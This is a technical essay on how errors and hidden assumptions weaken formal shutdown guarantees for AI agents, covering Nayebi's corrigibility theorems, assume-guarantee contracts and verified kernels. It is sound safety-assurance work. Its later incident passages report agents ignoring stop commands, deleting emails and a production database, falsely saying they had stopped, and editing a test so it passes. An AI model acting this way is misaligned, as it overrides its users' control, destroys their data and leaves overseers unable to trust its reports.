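Suppose the agent acts without approval with probability P. Making it wait in those cases would raise its expected score by at least 2.8 × P. If the agent's policy is within ε of the best possible expected score, 2.8 × P cannot exceed ε, so P is at most ε/2.8. The same argument covers lies and side effects. Adding the three limits gives Nayebi's second theorem:

probability of failure ≤ C × ε, where C = 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃

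The three Δs are the margins, here 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8, so C is about 1.96. The theorem sets ε to the planning error plus four times the model error. The planning error is how far the policy falls short of the best expected score, and the model error is the largest difference between the learned sum and the true one. If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the probability of failure is at most about 10 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require both errors to be about 0.0000001.

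Engineers can use a factor of two instead of four if they measure the planning error on the learned sum, which is the only sum they have. The limit then falls from 10 to about 6 percent.

However, the model error applies to the whole sum. If each of the five utilities is wrong by up to e, the sum can be wrong by up to 10.1 × e, so a model error of 0.01 allows an error of only about 0.001 in each utility. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help because it multiplies the errors too.

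Nayebi's abstract refers to learning each utility to a *mean-squared* error of ε, but the theorem requires a limit on the *largest* error over all possible histories. A learned sum that is exact for 9,999 histories in 10,000 and wrong by 1 for the last one has a mean-squared error of 0.0001, but its largest error is 1. With a planning error of 0.01, ε becomes 4.01 and the upper limit on the probability of failure is 7.9, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

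The paper's claims about how close the design is to practical use have become more cautious. An earlier version by Nayebi presented the design as the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested signals developers could take from current language models, such as using the probability of a stop token to measure deference. The February 2026 version calls it a complete formal solution, but not a turn-key solution for current language models.

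### Errors over many rounds

When the game has many rounds, acting without approval in one round might pay off in later ones. Nayebi's third theorem allows for this by requiring every margin to exceed the largest possible difference in later rewards:

Δ > ε₀, where ε₀ = 2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

B_max is the sum of the five weights, with the task weight multiplied by B. For the example weights, it is 10.1. Since the smallest margin is 0.8, γ must be below about 0.04.

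Other weights do little better, and the limit follows in four steps:

1. The low-impact margin is never larger than α₄, so α₄ must exceed ε₀.
2. α₂ and α₃ are larger than α₄, so they exceed ε₀ too.
3. For the deference margin to exceed ε₀, α₁ must be greater than α₃ + α₄/2 + ε₀/2, and therefore greater than 2ε₀.
4. B_max is then greater than 5ε₀. Putting this into the definition of ε₀ gives 1 > 10γ/(1 − γ), so γ must be below 1/11, or about 0.09.

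The appendix to Nayebi's earlier version gives a limit of 1/3 when c_min is −1. Its analysis raises one weight at a time, but raising α₄ also requires raising the three weights that must stay above it, which increases B_max. The February 2026 version has the same margin condition and definition of B_max, so the limit of 1/11 also applies to it.

For a larger γ, the appendix proposes clipping rewards to a maximum size b. This cannot make the argument work when γ is 1/2 or more, because no margin can exceed 2b after clipping, while later rewards can differ by up to 2bγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2b.

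An agent with γ below 1/11 hardly plans ahead. In the three-state model, a plain reward maximiser leaves its button connected at any γ below 0.5, so the invoice agent would behave safely without the five utilities wherever this theorem applies.

The theorem's other result concerns whether the human does better than if she had shut the agent down at the start. Let g be the lowest expected task reward in any history without a safety failure. The error the theorem tolerates is a fraction with g − B in its numerator. The task reward never exceeds B, so the tolerated error is zero if g equals B and otherwise negative, which is impossible. The result therefore covers only an error-free agent that earns the maximum reward in every round. The February 2026 version keeps the formula and states that the bound is non-vacuous when g is at least B, which happens only in this extreme case.

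Both conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. The result about the human's benefit allows shutdown to be worth up to B per round to her. If "off" is worth exactly 0, as in the original off-switch game, she benefits whenever the probability of failure is below g/(B + g). With B = 1 and g = 0.1, that threshold is about 9 percent.

The margin condition compares the agent with a corrected version of itself, and assumes that the corrected agent might earn the lowest possible reward in every later round while the uncorrected one earns the highest. But the corrected agent could simply keep waiting, truthfully and without side effects. If that option is always open, it can lose only task reward, at most 2Bα₅ per round, and the condition becomes

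Δ > 2 × B × α₅ × γ/(1 − γ)

The example weights now work for any γ below 0.8, and reducing α₅ to 0.01 raises that limit to 0.98. But the task then counts for so little that a model error of 0.01 could outweigh it.

The limit on failures can be loosened too. The third theorem multiplies the total error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. It measures the planning error from the start of the game, when a mistake in round 10 barely affects the discounted total, so a nearly optimal plan can still contain many late mistakes. If the agent instead plans nearly optimally from every situation it reaches, the limit grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. The table shows the largest planning error that keeps the limit on failure at 10 percent if the agent has learned its utilities perfectly:

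| Rounds | Third theorem, γ = 0.03, α₅ = 0.1 | Looser conditions, γ = 0.9, α₅ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.00044 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.000000012 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0000000000000003 | 0.005 |

At ten rounds, the error in the middle column is about as small as rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic. The right-hand column allows much larger errors, but 1,000 rounds would still require a planning error of about 0.00005 or less.

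### Two general error bounds

Many theorems about agents come with no error analysis. For those that use an MDP, two standard results can fill the gap.

The *simulation lemma* compares the value of the same policy in two MDPs, such as a model and the real system. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R and differ by at most ε_R between the two. Suppose also that, after any action in any state, the probability of ending up in any given set of next states differs by at most ε_P. The policy's two values then differ by at most

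ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × R/(1 − γ)²

The first term is the discounted sum of the reward errors over all steps. The second has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a wrong transition can happen at any step and can affect every reward the agent earns afterwards.

An assessor could apply the lemma to the plain invoice agent with γ = 0.9, supposing that its operator presses the button on 0.5 percent of steps. Working is worth about 9.57 and disconnecting the button is worth 9, so the agent leaves it connected. If the rewards are exact, then by the lemma each value is off by at most 90 × ε_P. The order of the two options is safe as long as twice this amount is below 0.57, so ε_P can be at most about 0.3 percentage points. This is a little less than half the actual margin, since the agent would switch to disconnecting the button only when the true chance of a press reached 1.2 percent, an error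 of about 0.7 points. At γ = 0.99, however, the factor of 90 becomes 9,900.

The calculation also shows why an assessor should look for the gap between the best safe option and the best unsafe one. A proof that shows the safe option is best, but not by how much, establishes no tolerance for error, and if the two options are exactly tied, no tolerance exists.

The simulation lemma bounds the error in discounted value, which gives little weight to events far in the future. A claim like "the agent will not disconnect its button in the next 1,000 steps" is about the probability of an event, so the *coupling bound* is more useful. The idea is to run the model and the real system side by side, using the same random draws as far as possible. If their transition probabilities differ by at most ε, the two runs can be matched so that they diverge with probability at most ε at each step. The chance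 that they diverge within T steps is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which is at most T × ε. The probability of any event in those T steps therefore differs between the model and the real system by no more than this bound.

With a per-step error of 0.0001, the bound is about 0.1 over 1,000 steps and 0.63 over 10,000. A system can reach these figures. Suppose a fault that lets the agent bypass its button has zero probability in the model but occurs with probability 0.0001 at each step in the real system. The real chance of a bypass over 1,000 steps is then about one in ten. The same bound applies if the deployed agent departs from the theorem's policy with a small probability at each step, and the two kinds of error add up.

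### Why average test error is not enough

As stated here, both bounds require a limit on the error for every state and action. A test usually measures the average error over a dataset, and that average can be small even if the errors are large where they matter.

Suppose a learned model of the office is accurate except when the operator is reaching for the button, which happens on one in 10,000 steps in the logs. The model's average error over the logs is then at most 0.0001, which looks small enough for the calculation above. But if the deployed agent encounters this situation on one in 100 steps, the average error per step can be 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the coupling bound then exceeds 99.99 percent, so it rules out almost nothing.

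To get an upper limit on the agent's average error in deployment, multiply its average error on the test data by a ratio. For each situation, divide how often the deployed agent meets it by how often it occurs in the test data, and use the largest result, which is 100 in this example. If the agent meets a situation that never occurs in the test data, no finite ratio exists and the test average doesn't limit the error in deployment.

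Optimisation tends to make this worse. An agent that maximises a learned reward favours the actions with the highest estimates, including those whose estimates are high only by mistake. Its choices can therefore lead it to situations where the model is wrong, even if those situations were rare in the data.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a measured error rate can depend heavily on the test set. Their repaired checks wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged outputs, which suggested an error rate of at most 1.8 percent. When they damaged the outputs in new ways, the same checks wrongly accepted 23.3 percent.

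Some results require only a small average error, not a limit on the largest error. The proof of Nayebi's second theorem uses only expected errors, so it still works if the average error is small over the histories the trained agent produces and over those its corrected version would produce. The coupling bound needs only a small average error along the agent's own runs. Engineers can estimate these averages by testing the agent they intend to deploy instead of relying on old logs. But to show with 95 percent confidence that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 steps, they need about 30,000 independent, error-free trials under the conditions the agent will meet in operation.

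## Writing assumptions as contracts between components

A guarantee about one part of a system often depends on a part that somebody else wrote. Q-learning, for example, is unaffected by interruptions only if the training log records the action the operator forced on the agent, so a theorem about the learning algorithm depends on the logging code. A contract makes this dependence explicit by pairing the algorithm's guarantee with an assumption about the log. Whoever maintains the log then has to make that assumption true.

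In *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, Filippidis and Murray (2015) trace the method to Tony Hoare's logic for ordinary software, in which a proof shows that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds after it finishes. But many systems, such as the computer that controls a nuclear reactor, have to keep responding and never finish. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) adapted the method to processes that exchange messages, and specified each process by a pair of assertions. Cliff Jones in 1983 developed a version for programs that share memory, and a year later Amir Pnueli wrote such pairs in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". Abadi and Lamport (1995) then proved general theorems about combining these specifications in *Conjoining Specifications*.

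Abadi and Lamport observe that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Engineers who build a component for one known system can leave its assumptions implicit and check them against the other parts. The makers of a reusable component, such as a coding agent that thousands of companies install, don't know where it will run, so they have to write its assumptions down.

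### The basic rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system which contains component M and satisfies assumption A also has property P. The simplest rule combines two such claims:

1. ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: M₁ ensures P whenever A holds.
2. ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: M₂ ensures A without any assumption of its own.

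It follows that M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

Suppose the invoice agent's office wants no payment to finish more than 2 seconds after the operator presses the stop button, and call this requirement P. M₁, the program that makes the payments, checks a stop flag immediately before each payment, and a payment takes at most 1 second. M₂ is a relay that reads the button every 0.5 seconds and takes up to 0.3 seconds to raise the flag. The button stays down once pressed. A is the assumption that the flag goes up within 1 second of a press.

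If A holds, the last payment starts less than 1 second after the press and finishes less than 2 seconds after it, so M₁ ensures P. The relay raises the flag within 0.8 seconds, so M₂ ensures A. The proof about the payment program doesn't depend on how often the relay reads the button, so an engineer can install any relay that satisfies A without redoing that proof. But if someone changes the relay to read the button every 2 seconds to save power, it no longer ensures A, and the proof of P fails even if the payment program is unchanged.

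For programs that communicate with each other, *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves that the rule is sound, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever two components together have property P, some assumption makes both premises true. This completeness is of limited use because the proof uses M₂ itself as the assumption, which saves no work. Abadi and Lamport dismiss the completeness of their decomposition theorems as "of no significance" for a similar reason. Splitting a proof helps only if a simple assumption, such as the 1-second limit, can replace a full description of the other component.

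### The weakest assumption

An assumption can also be too strict. If A required the flag to go up within 0.5 seconds, the payment program would still ensure P, but the office would have to reject a relay that is good enough. The *weakest assumption*, here the 1-second limit, is the one that M₂ satisfies exactly when M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

The off-switch theorem, with its perfectly rational human, demands far more than the weakest assumption. In the earlier example of an action worth either +3 or −5, with f as the chance of a false alarm and m as the chance of a miss, the robot has no reason to bypass the human exactly when

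2.1f + 1.5m ≤ 1.5

This is the weakest assumption about her errors, and many careless people would satisfy it. However, it becomes stricter as the robot grows more certain that the action is good, so her side of the contract can become much harder to meet even though its wording stays the same.

Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate weakest assumptions for components that are too complex to analyse directly. In their case study, an aircraft steers along a taxiway using position estimates from a neural network that processes camera images. The controller and the aircraft's motion are simple enough to model as finite machines, but the camera and the network are not. The first step is to check that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if the estimates are perfect, which exposes any faults in the controller itself. The calculation then goes roughly as follows:

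1. Combine the model of the controller and aircraft with a machine that enters an error state when the aircraft leaves the taxiway.
2. Hide every event that the controller and aircraft do not share with the camera and network.
3. Mark as errors all states from which the aircraft can leave the taxiway whatever the network does next.
4. Treat a sequence of events as an error if it could lead to an error state in any way.
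5. Delete the error states. The remaining sequences make up the weakest assumption.

Engineers can use the result as a requirement when they train and test the network, or as a monitor during operation. But this assumption refers to the aircraft's actual position, which the aircraft can only estimate, using the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculate an assumption that refers only to the estimates. It is stricter because it has to exclude every sequence of estimates that might be unsafe.

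The off-switch theorem has the same problem, because it refers to the human's true utility, which no log records. Engineers can check an assumption only if it is about things a log contains, such as the human's answers and the changes she later reverses.

### Replacing one component with another

One contract *refines* another if its assumption is the same or weaker and its guarantee is the same or stronger. A component that satisfies the first contract can replace one that satisfies the second, and the rest of the proof remains valid.

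Suppose a new payment program allows the flag to take up to 1.5 seconds and guarantees that no payment finishes more than 1.9 seconds after a press. Its contract refines the old one. Another program lowers that limit to 1.2 seconds, but only if the flag goes up within 0.7 seconds. Despite this tighter limit, the second program breaks the proof, because the relay can take 0.8 seconds and the contract guarantees nothing in that case.

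Theorems can improve on one another in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the robot's incentive to wait for an error-prone human by assuming that its belief about U follows a normal distribution. Wängberg and colleagues, who consider this assumption typically unrealistic, showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the distributions of its beliefs and the human's errors. Their result therefore covers the earlier case and many others.

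When a contract's assumption fails, the contract allows the component to do anything. In the words of *A Logical View of Composition*, a system's obligations are then "void". In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with two programs that satisfy the same contract. Both calculate the length of a journey from lines of text that each contain a time, a latitude and a longitude, but the first program reads one number at a time and the second reads whole lines. If a new sensor adds the altitude to each line, the first program mistakes the altitude for the next line's time, while the second ignores it. If the line breaks disappear, the first program still works, but the second reads only the first point and returns a wrong distance without warning. Sokolsky and colleagues therefore add a clause to the contract that requires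 an alarm whenever the assumption fails. Researchers also check contracts on language-model agents while the agents run.

### When two components rely on each other

*Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that the basic rule does not support circular reasoning, in which each component's guarantee is the other's assumption. Abadi and Lamport use two tiny processes to show when such reasoning works. One repeatedly copies d into c, the other copies c into d, and both variables start at 0.

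The first process guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. We can correctly conclude that both values are always 0. The first process also guarantees that c eventually becomes 1 if d eventually becomes 1, and the second guarantees the reverse. But it would be wrong to conclude that both values eventually become 1, because they stay at 0 forever.

The difference is in how the two kinds of property can fail. "Always 0" can fail only at a particular moment, and the first process to change its value would break its guarantee while the other's was still intact. Computer scientists call this a *safety property*, meaning that nothing bad has happened yet. "Eventually 1" is a *liveness property*, meaning that something good happens at some point. It can fail without either process doing anything wrong at any particular moment. In an example from Filippidis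 and Murray, Alice promises to act after Bob does and Bob promises to act after Alice does, so both have kept their promises if neither ever acts.

Abadi and Lamport make the argument exact for safety properties by requiring that if a component's assumption holds through step n, its guarantee must hold through step n + 1. Two components with such contracts both behave correctly at the start, therefore at the next step, and so on. Abadi and Lamport point out that a plain "if A, then G" is too weak because it allows a component to violate G first if its surroundings violate A later.

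A stop button can fail when two components' liveness guarantees depend on each other. Suppose an agent starts to shut down only after a supervisor program confirms that it has saved the agent's files, but the supervisor saves the files only after the agent has started to shut down. Pressing the button then does nothing, even though both components follow their contracts, because each is waiting for the other.

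Adding a deadline makes the fault detectable. Suppose each program has 10 seconds from the press to do its part. After 9 seconds the supervisor has not yet missed its deadline, so under the one-step rule the agent must be off by second 10, whether or not it has received a confirmation. An agent that keeps waiting for one violates this contract, and a test with a silent supervisor will show the violation. Shutdown requirements also need deadlines because a log, however long, cannot disprove the claim that the agent shuts down at some point after a press.

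Combining contracts can also introduce an assumption that belongs to neither component. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues that hold N items each through a channel that holds one more, and want to prove that together they behave like one queue that holds 2N + 1. In the notation they chose, the proof works only if different components never change their outputs at the same instant. A different notation would not have required this condition. Someone still has to decide whether the real components meet it or it is only a product of the notation.

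### How failure probabilities add

However the failures are related, the chance that at least one assumption fails is never greater than the sum of the individual chances. If a proof needs five assumptions and each fails in at most 1 percent of cases, all five hold in at least 95 percent. At least one assumption fails in up to 4.9 percent of cases if the failures are independent, and in up to 1 percent if they always occur together. If a proof needs twelve assumptions and the sum is limited to 1 percent, divided equally, each can fail in at most one case in 1,200.

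As with average test error, the cases must be those in which the guarantee matters. If the agent's own runaway jobs overload the relay, the relay may fail for half of all presses even if it is overloaded only 1 percent of the time.

Other assumptions have no useful failure rate. If training gave an agent the wrong goal, every copy of the agent has that goal, so a percentage can only express the assessor's uncertainty.

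### A checklist from cyber-physical systems

Li and colleagues collected the assumptions engineers make when they prove properties of robots, vehicles and similar systems. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024, and sorted the assumptions into 14 kinds. Some assumptions belonged to several kinds, so there were 637 labels. Of these, 53.8 percent concerned modelling, mostly the mathematical form of the model and how well it fits the real system. Only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception, and explicit assumptions about human behaviour were rare.

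The figure for human behaviour is low partly because Li and colleagues left out research on human interaction. They also left out security and real-time scheduling. A claim about shutdown depends on all three, because a person has to press the button, nobody must interfere with the signal, and the signal has to arrive in time. The survey is therefore a better guide to what kinds of assumption exist than to how often each kind matters for a stop button.

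Some of its other findings apply more directly. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started in certain states, just as the off-switch game starts with a working switch. Assumptions about sensors were often unstated, even where safety depended on them. One paper that did state such an assumption allowed at most k missing measurements out of any m consecutive ones. A contract for a stop line could use the same form, with test signals in place of measurements.

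The 14 kinds make a practical checklist. Here each one becomes a question about a coding agent with a stop command:

| Kind of assumption | Question |
|---|---|
| Physical dynamics | Does cutting the power stop the agent, or does it also run elsewhere? |
| Environment and other agents | What else can change the files or restart the agent? |
| Human behaviour | Who gives the stop command, and how reliably? |
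| System abstraction | Which states and actions does the theorem leave out? |
| Model validity | For which tasks does the model match what the agent does? |
| Starting states | Does the proof require the stop command to work at the start? |
| Actuation limits | Can the software interrupt every type of command? |
| Sensing | How often does a press fail to register? |
| Perception | Does the agent recognise a request to stop in any wording? |
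| Timing and scheduling | How long after a stop can a file still change? |
| Neural regularity | Can a small change in wording make the agent stop asking for approval? |
| Neural architecture | How much of the conversation can the network take in? |
| Faults and tampering | Who or what could block the command? |
| Fixed tools and priors | Which outside tools, such as a test suite, have to be correct? |

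None of the 14 kinds deals specifically with an agent's goal, so for a shutdown theorem the assessor should also ask what the agent is trying to maximise.

### A register for a coding agent

Li and colleagues remark that contract frameworks treat assumptions as statements to prove, although many concern the informal world outside the model. For example, nobody can prove that a developer will notice a dangerous command. An assessor can still record who is responsible for the assumption and what observation would show it to be false.

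The register below does this for the one-round off-switch theorem, applied to a coding agent that edits a developer's files and runs commands on her computer. Proposing a command corresponds to waiting in the game, and running it without approval corresponds to bypassing the switch. The agent's settings determine whether it can wait. According to the reply to a 2026 bug report, *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, the code editor Cursor has one mode in which its agent needs approval for any command not on a list, and another in which it runs everything without asking. The theorem does not apply to an agent in the second mode, because that agent cannot wait.

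| Assumption | Who or what must make it true | Observation that would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer lets a command run exactly when that is at least as good for her as stopping it | The developer | She approves a harmful command that a tester has planted, or stops a useful one |
| She knows everything relevant that the agent knows | The approval screen | The agent has read something that changes the command's effect, and the screen omits it |
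| The agent chooses whatever it expects to be best for her | The training process | It makes a failing test pass by editing the test |
| The agent considers it possible that a command would help her and that it would harm her | The trained model | It reports certainty about commands that she then rejects |
| Both know the rules, including what "stop" does | The manual and the interface | She expects "stop" to halt a running command, and it does not |
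| No command runs until she approves it, and then only that command runs | The approval gate | The log contains a command without a matching approval |
| Her stop command reaches the agent | The program that passes on her messages | The agent's next input does not contain the command |
| After a stop, nothing more happens | The program that executes commands | A file changes after the stop |
| Asking costs nothing | The training score and the developer's work schedule | The agent scores lower when it asks, or she turns approvals off to save time |
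| Her answer is the agent's only way to learn what she wants | The access permissions | The agent reads her messages before it decides |
| There is one decision, and nothing follows it | The task set-up | The agent makes another proposal in the same session |
| Stopping is worth exactly 0, however it comes about | The backup system | A stop halfway through a command leaves her project broken |

Garber and colleagues assume that both players know the rules, and they call this assumption standard. The Cursor case shows how it can fail. A user complained that the agent kept changing files and even committed code after he pressed "stop". According to the reply, the button ends the agent's current turn, but a command already running can continue until it finishes. The user objected that nobody should have to discover this from unexpected changes to their files.

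The case also shows that an observation is useful only if somebody can make it. Cursor's records showed that both requests the user listed had completed normally, but the logs did not capture what happened on his computer, so the reply asked for a screen recording. An agent's own account cannot replace a record of what happened. In another bug report, *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, the agent said it had stopped and was waiting for instructions, then immediately began a new task.

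Sometimes the wrong component is responsible for an assumption. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had told an agent connected to her inbox to ask for approval before acting. It tried to delete her emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop, until she terminated it on the computer that hosted it. She said that the agent had lost her instruction when its software condensed the conversation to save space. The approval rule was a message that the agent had to remember, whereas a gate outside the agent could have blocked unapproved actions even after the message was lost.

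A stop command is also useless if the harm is done before anyone can react. In Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, says that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in a single request to the cloud provider. The register lists the approval gate and the backup system separately, but a request like this can defeat both if the gate lets it through and it can reach the backups.

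These incidents show that such failures occur, but the assessor cannot use them to decide any entry for a different product or configuration. To do that, the assessor has to turn each entry into a contract precise enough to test. For example, the program that executes commands might guarantee that no project file changes more than 2 seconds after a stop, on the assumption that the operating system can end every process the agent has started. Some component or person must then be responsible for making this assumption hold, since a command could start a process on another machine, which the developer's operating system does not control.

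## Settling assumptions before deployment

The coding agent's contract assumed that the operating system can end every process the agent has started. Engineers can establish such an assumption by proving it, by building the system so that it must be true, or by checking every case in a finite model. If they can do none of these, they can run trials, which only give an upper bound on how often the assumption fails, or accept it and record that they did.

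### Proving it of a component

Proof works best for small programs with exact specifications. The best-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to *seL4* (Heiser 2026), the first proof that the kernel's code matches its specification took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C code. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Some research programmes aim at guarantees for whole AI systems, but this growth in effort is a reason to prefer Carey's proposal of a small verified stop module.

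A verified kernel would help with the coding agent's contract. In a system built on seL4, a manager program can remove a whole group of other programs by withdrawing the access rights it gave them. But the proof covers only one machine, so the contract would still have a gap for processes on other machines.

Proving an assumption requires first writing it in a formal language, which is error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of the models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The figure may not hold for other languages or models, but with any of them a wrong translation can still be grammatical, and a proof tool will accept it without a warning.

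### Making it true by construction

Suppose the invoice agent's stop button opens the circuit that powers its computer, and no software can close that circuit again. No command can then disconnect the button, so the assumption no longer depends on the agent's reward function, discount factor or beliefs about the operator.

Engineers can also choose how such a circuit fails. If the power stays on only while a current flows through the button's wire, a broken wire stops the agent unnecessarily instead of silently disabling the button. This design still assumes that the relay's contacts don't weld together, that no backup battery keeps the computer running, and that no copy of the agent runs on another machine. Cutting the power can also leave a payment half finished, so the office needs a way to repair that.

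Software can restrict an agent in a similar way. Under the seL4 kernel, a program can use only the memory and channels for which it holds a *capability*, a token that grants access to one particular object. Designers could give the invoice agent a channel to an approval gate and give only the gate a channel to the bank. The property that no payment goes out without approval then depends on the gate and the kernel, so designers can establish it without studying the agent.

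Heiser contrasts this with mainstream operating systems, which keep lists of who may access what. On those systems, an attacker can trick a privileged program into using its own rights on the attacker's behalf. For example, an invoice agent with no right to make payments might get the accounting program to make one.

Someone still has to assign the capabilities correctly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, the security guarantees hold only if the system's setup meets stated requirements, such as giving isolated components no write access to each other. For some configurations, a verified program reads a description of the permitted access and sets up the system to match at startup.

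### Checking every case

The stop contract from the invoice office is small enough to check exhaustively. With time measured in tenths of a second, the model needs five values for the relay's 0.5-second clock, four for its delay of up to 0.3 seconds, two for the flag, eleven for the payment's progress and 22 for the time since the press, including "not yet pressed". That makes 9,680 combinations. A model checker can check them all in moments and confirm that no payment finishes more than 2 seconds after a press.

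Exhaustive checks find the rare coincidences that testers miss, such as a button press that arrives just after the relay has read the button. But ten more yes-or-no variables raise the number of combinations to about 10 million, and forty raise it to about 10 million billion. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, name this growth as a reason formal methods are hard to scale to systems that learn.

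The check also covers only what the model contains. The model of the invoice office leaves out anything that happens between one tenth of a second and the next, and it assumes the relay's 0.3-second limit. Engineers have to establish that limit separately, perhaps from the relay's design or by measurement.

### Running trials

If an assumption fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 percent when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n trials without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes the 30,000 trials mentioned earlier, or about three weeks at one minute per trial. A limit of one in a million would take nearly six years at the same speed.

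One failure in the 30,000 trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Engineers will usually want to fix the fault instead of accepting the higher limit. If they do, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The trials must also be independent and match the conditions of use. Thirty thousand presses during the same three tasks are little evidence of what happens during a fourth. The tests should also include presses while the network is overloaded or the agent is in the middle of a long command.

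Nobody can prove that people or worn hardware will always behave as a theorem assumes, so trials are often the only evidence about them. Because trials can't show that a failure is impossible, they can't establish that an assumption always holds. If the theorem requires that, the assessor needs a version that tolerates a small failure rate.

### Accepting what remains

Every proof about a physical system rests on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seL4's assumptions in plain words, including the consistency of the logic itself. It argues that a complete list is not a weakness, because people then have to examine only a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code.

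For each accepted assumption, an assessor should record who accepted it, why, and which changes would reopen the question. For example, an office might accept that its operator will sometimes miss a bad payment, as long as the bank refuses any payment above 1,000 euros. If someone later raises that limit, the reason no longer holds, even though the operator is as careful as before.

### Where verified systems have failed

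The seL4 kernel shows that a proof can protect the code it covers, but not the code outside it. The seL4 Foundation reports no functional defect in the verified code since researchers finished the main proof in 2009, but says it found small defects in every class of unverified code over the same period. This is the project's own account, but anyone can inspect the code and the proofs.

A verified stop program would leave similar gaps:

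| What the seL4 proof takes for granted | Counterpart for a verified stop program |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors | The code that reads the button's electrical signal |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code | The program's state after a restart |
| Hardware that works as the model predicts | The relay and its power supply |
| Correct management of the processor's caches | Whether the program sees the current value of the stop flag |
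| No device that misuses direct access to memory | A graphics card under the agent's control that could overwrite the flag |

In July 2026 one of the proof's assumptions, that cache maintenance does not affect the kernel's behaviour, turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes how a program could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The fault was in all previous versions for certain 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones.

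Systems built with two of the project's standard frameworks were not exposed to the crash, because their components never receive the capabilities needed to trigger it. This built-in restriction protected them despite the gap in the proof. For the next version, developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues fixed in that version.

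Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such gaps deliberately. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated network packets, and compared the systems with one another. They found 16 bugs:

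| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when only part of it arrived |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client was always true |

None of the 16 bugs found in the three prototypes was in a verified protocol, although the study lasted more than eight months and specifically covered the protocols. Unverified systems of the same kind have many protocol bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code. The sample is small, but the pattern matches seL4's.

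One of the 11 bugs shows that code generated from a verified function can still crash. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while listing what the first had missed. The proof established what the function computes, but not how much memory it needs. An agent's shutdown routine could fail the same way if it has to list every open file before it stops.

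The specification bugs are harder to find by running the system, because the programs may behave correctly. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that recognises duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification, since the specification didn't require duplicates to be recognised. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this omission and had not meant the specification to cover duplicates. Tomb and Joshi's notion of coverage is meant to catch gaps like this.

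CompCert is a verified compiler, which translates a program's C source code into instructions for a processor. Its proof shows that if CompCert succeeds in translating a program, and the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, the result behaves as the source code specifies (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*).

Researchers tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers. They found bugs in every compiler and reported 325 in all. In CompCert, they found six bugs that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the source. They also found that CompCert's model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, although a later tool caught the resulting errors. The developer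 then extended the verified part. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors. The seL4 Foundation cites this result as evidence for the strength of proofs like CompCert's.

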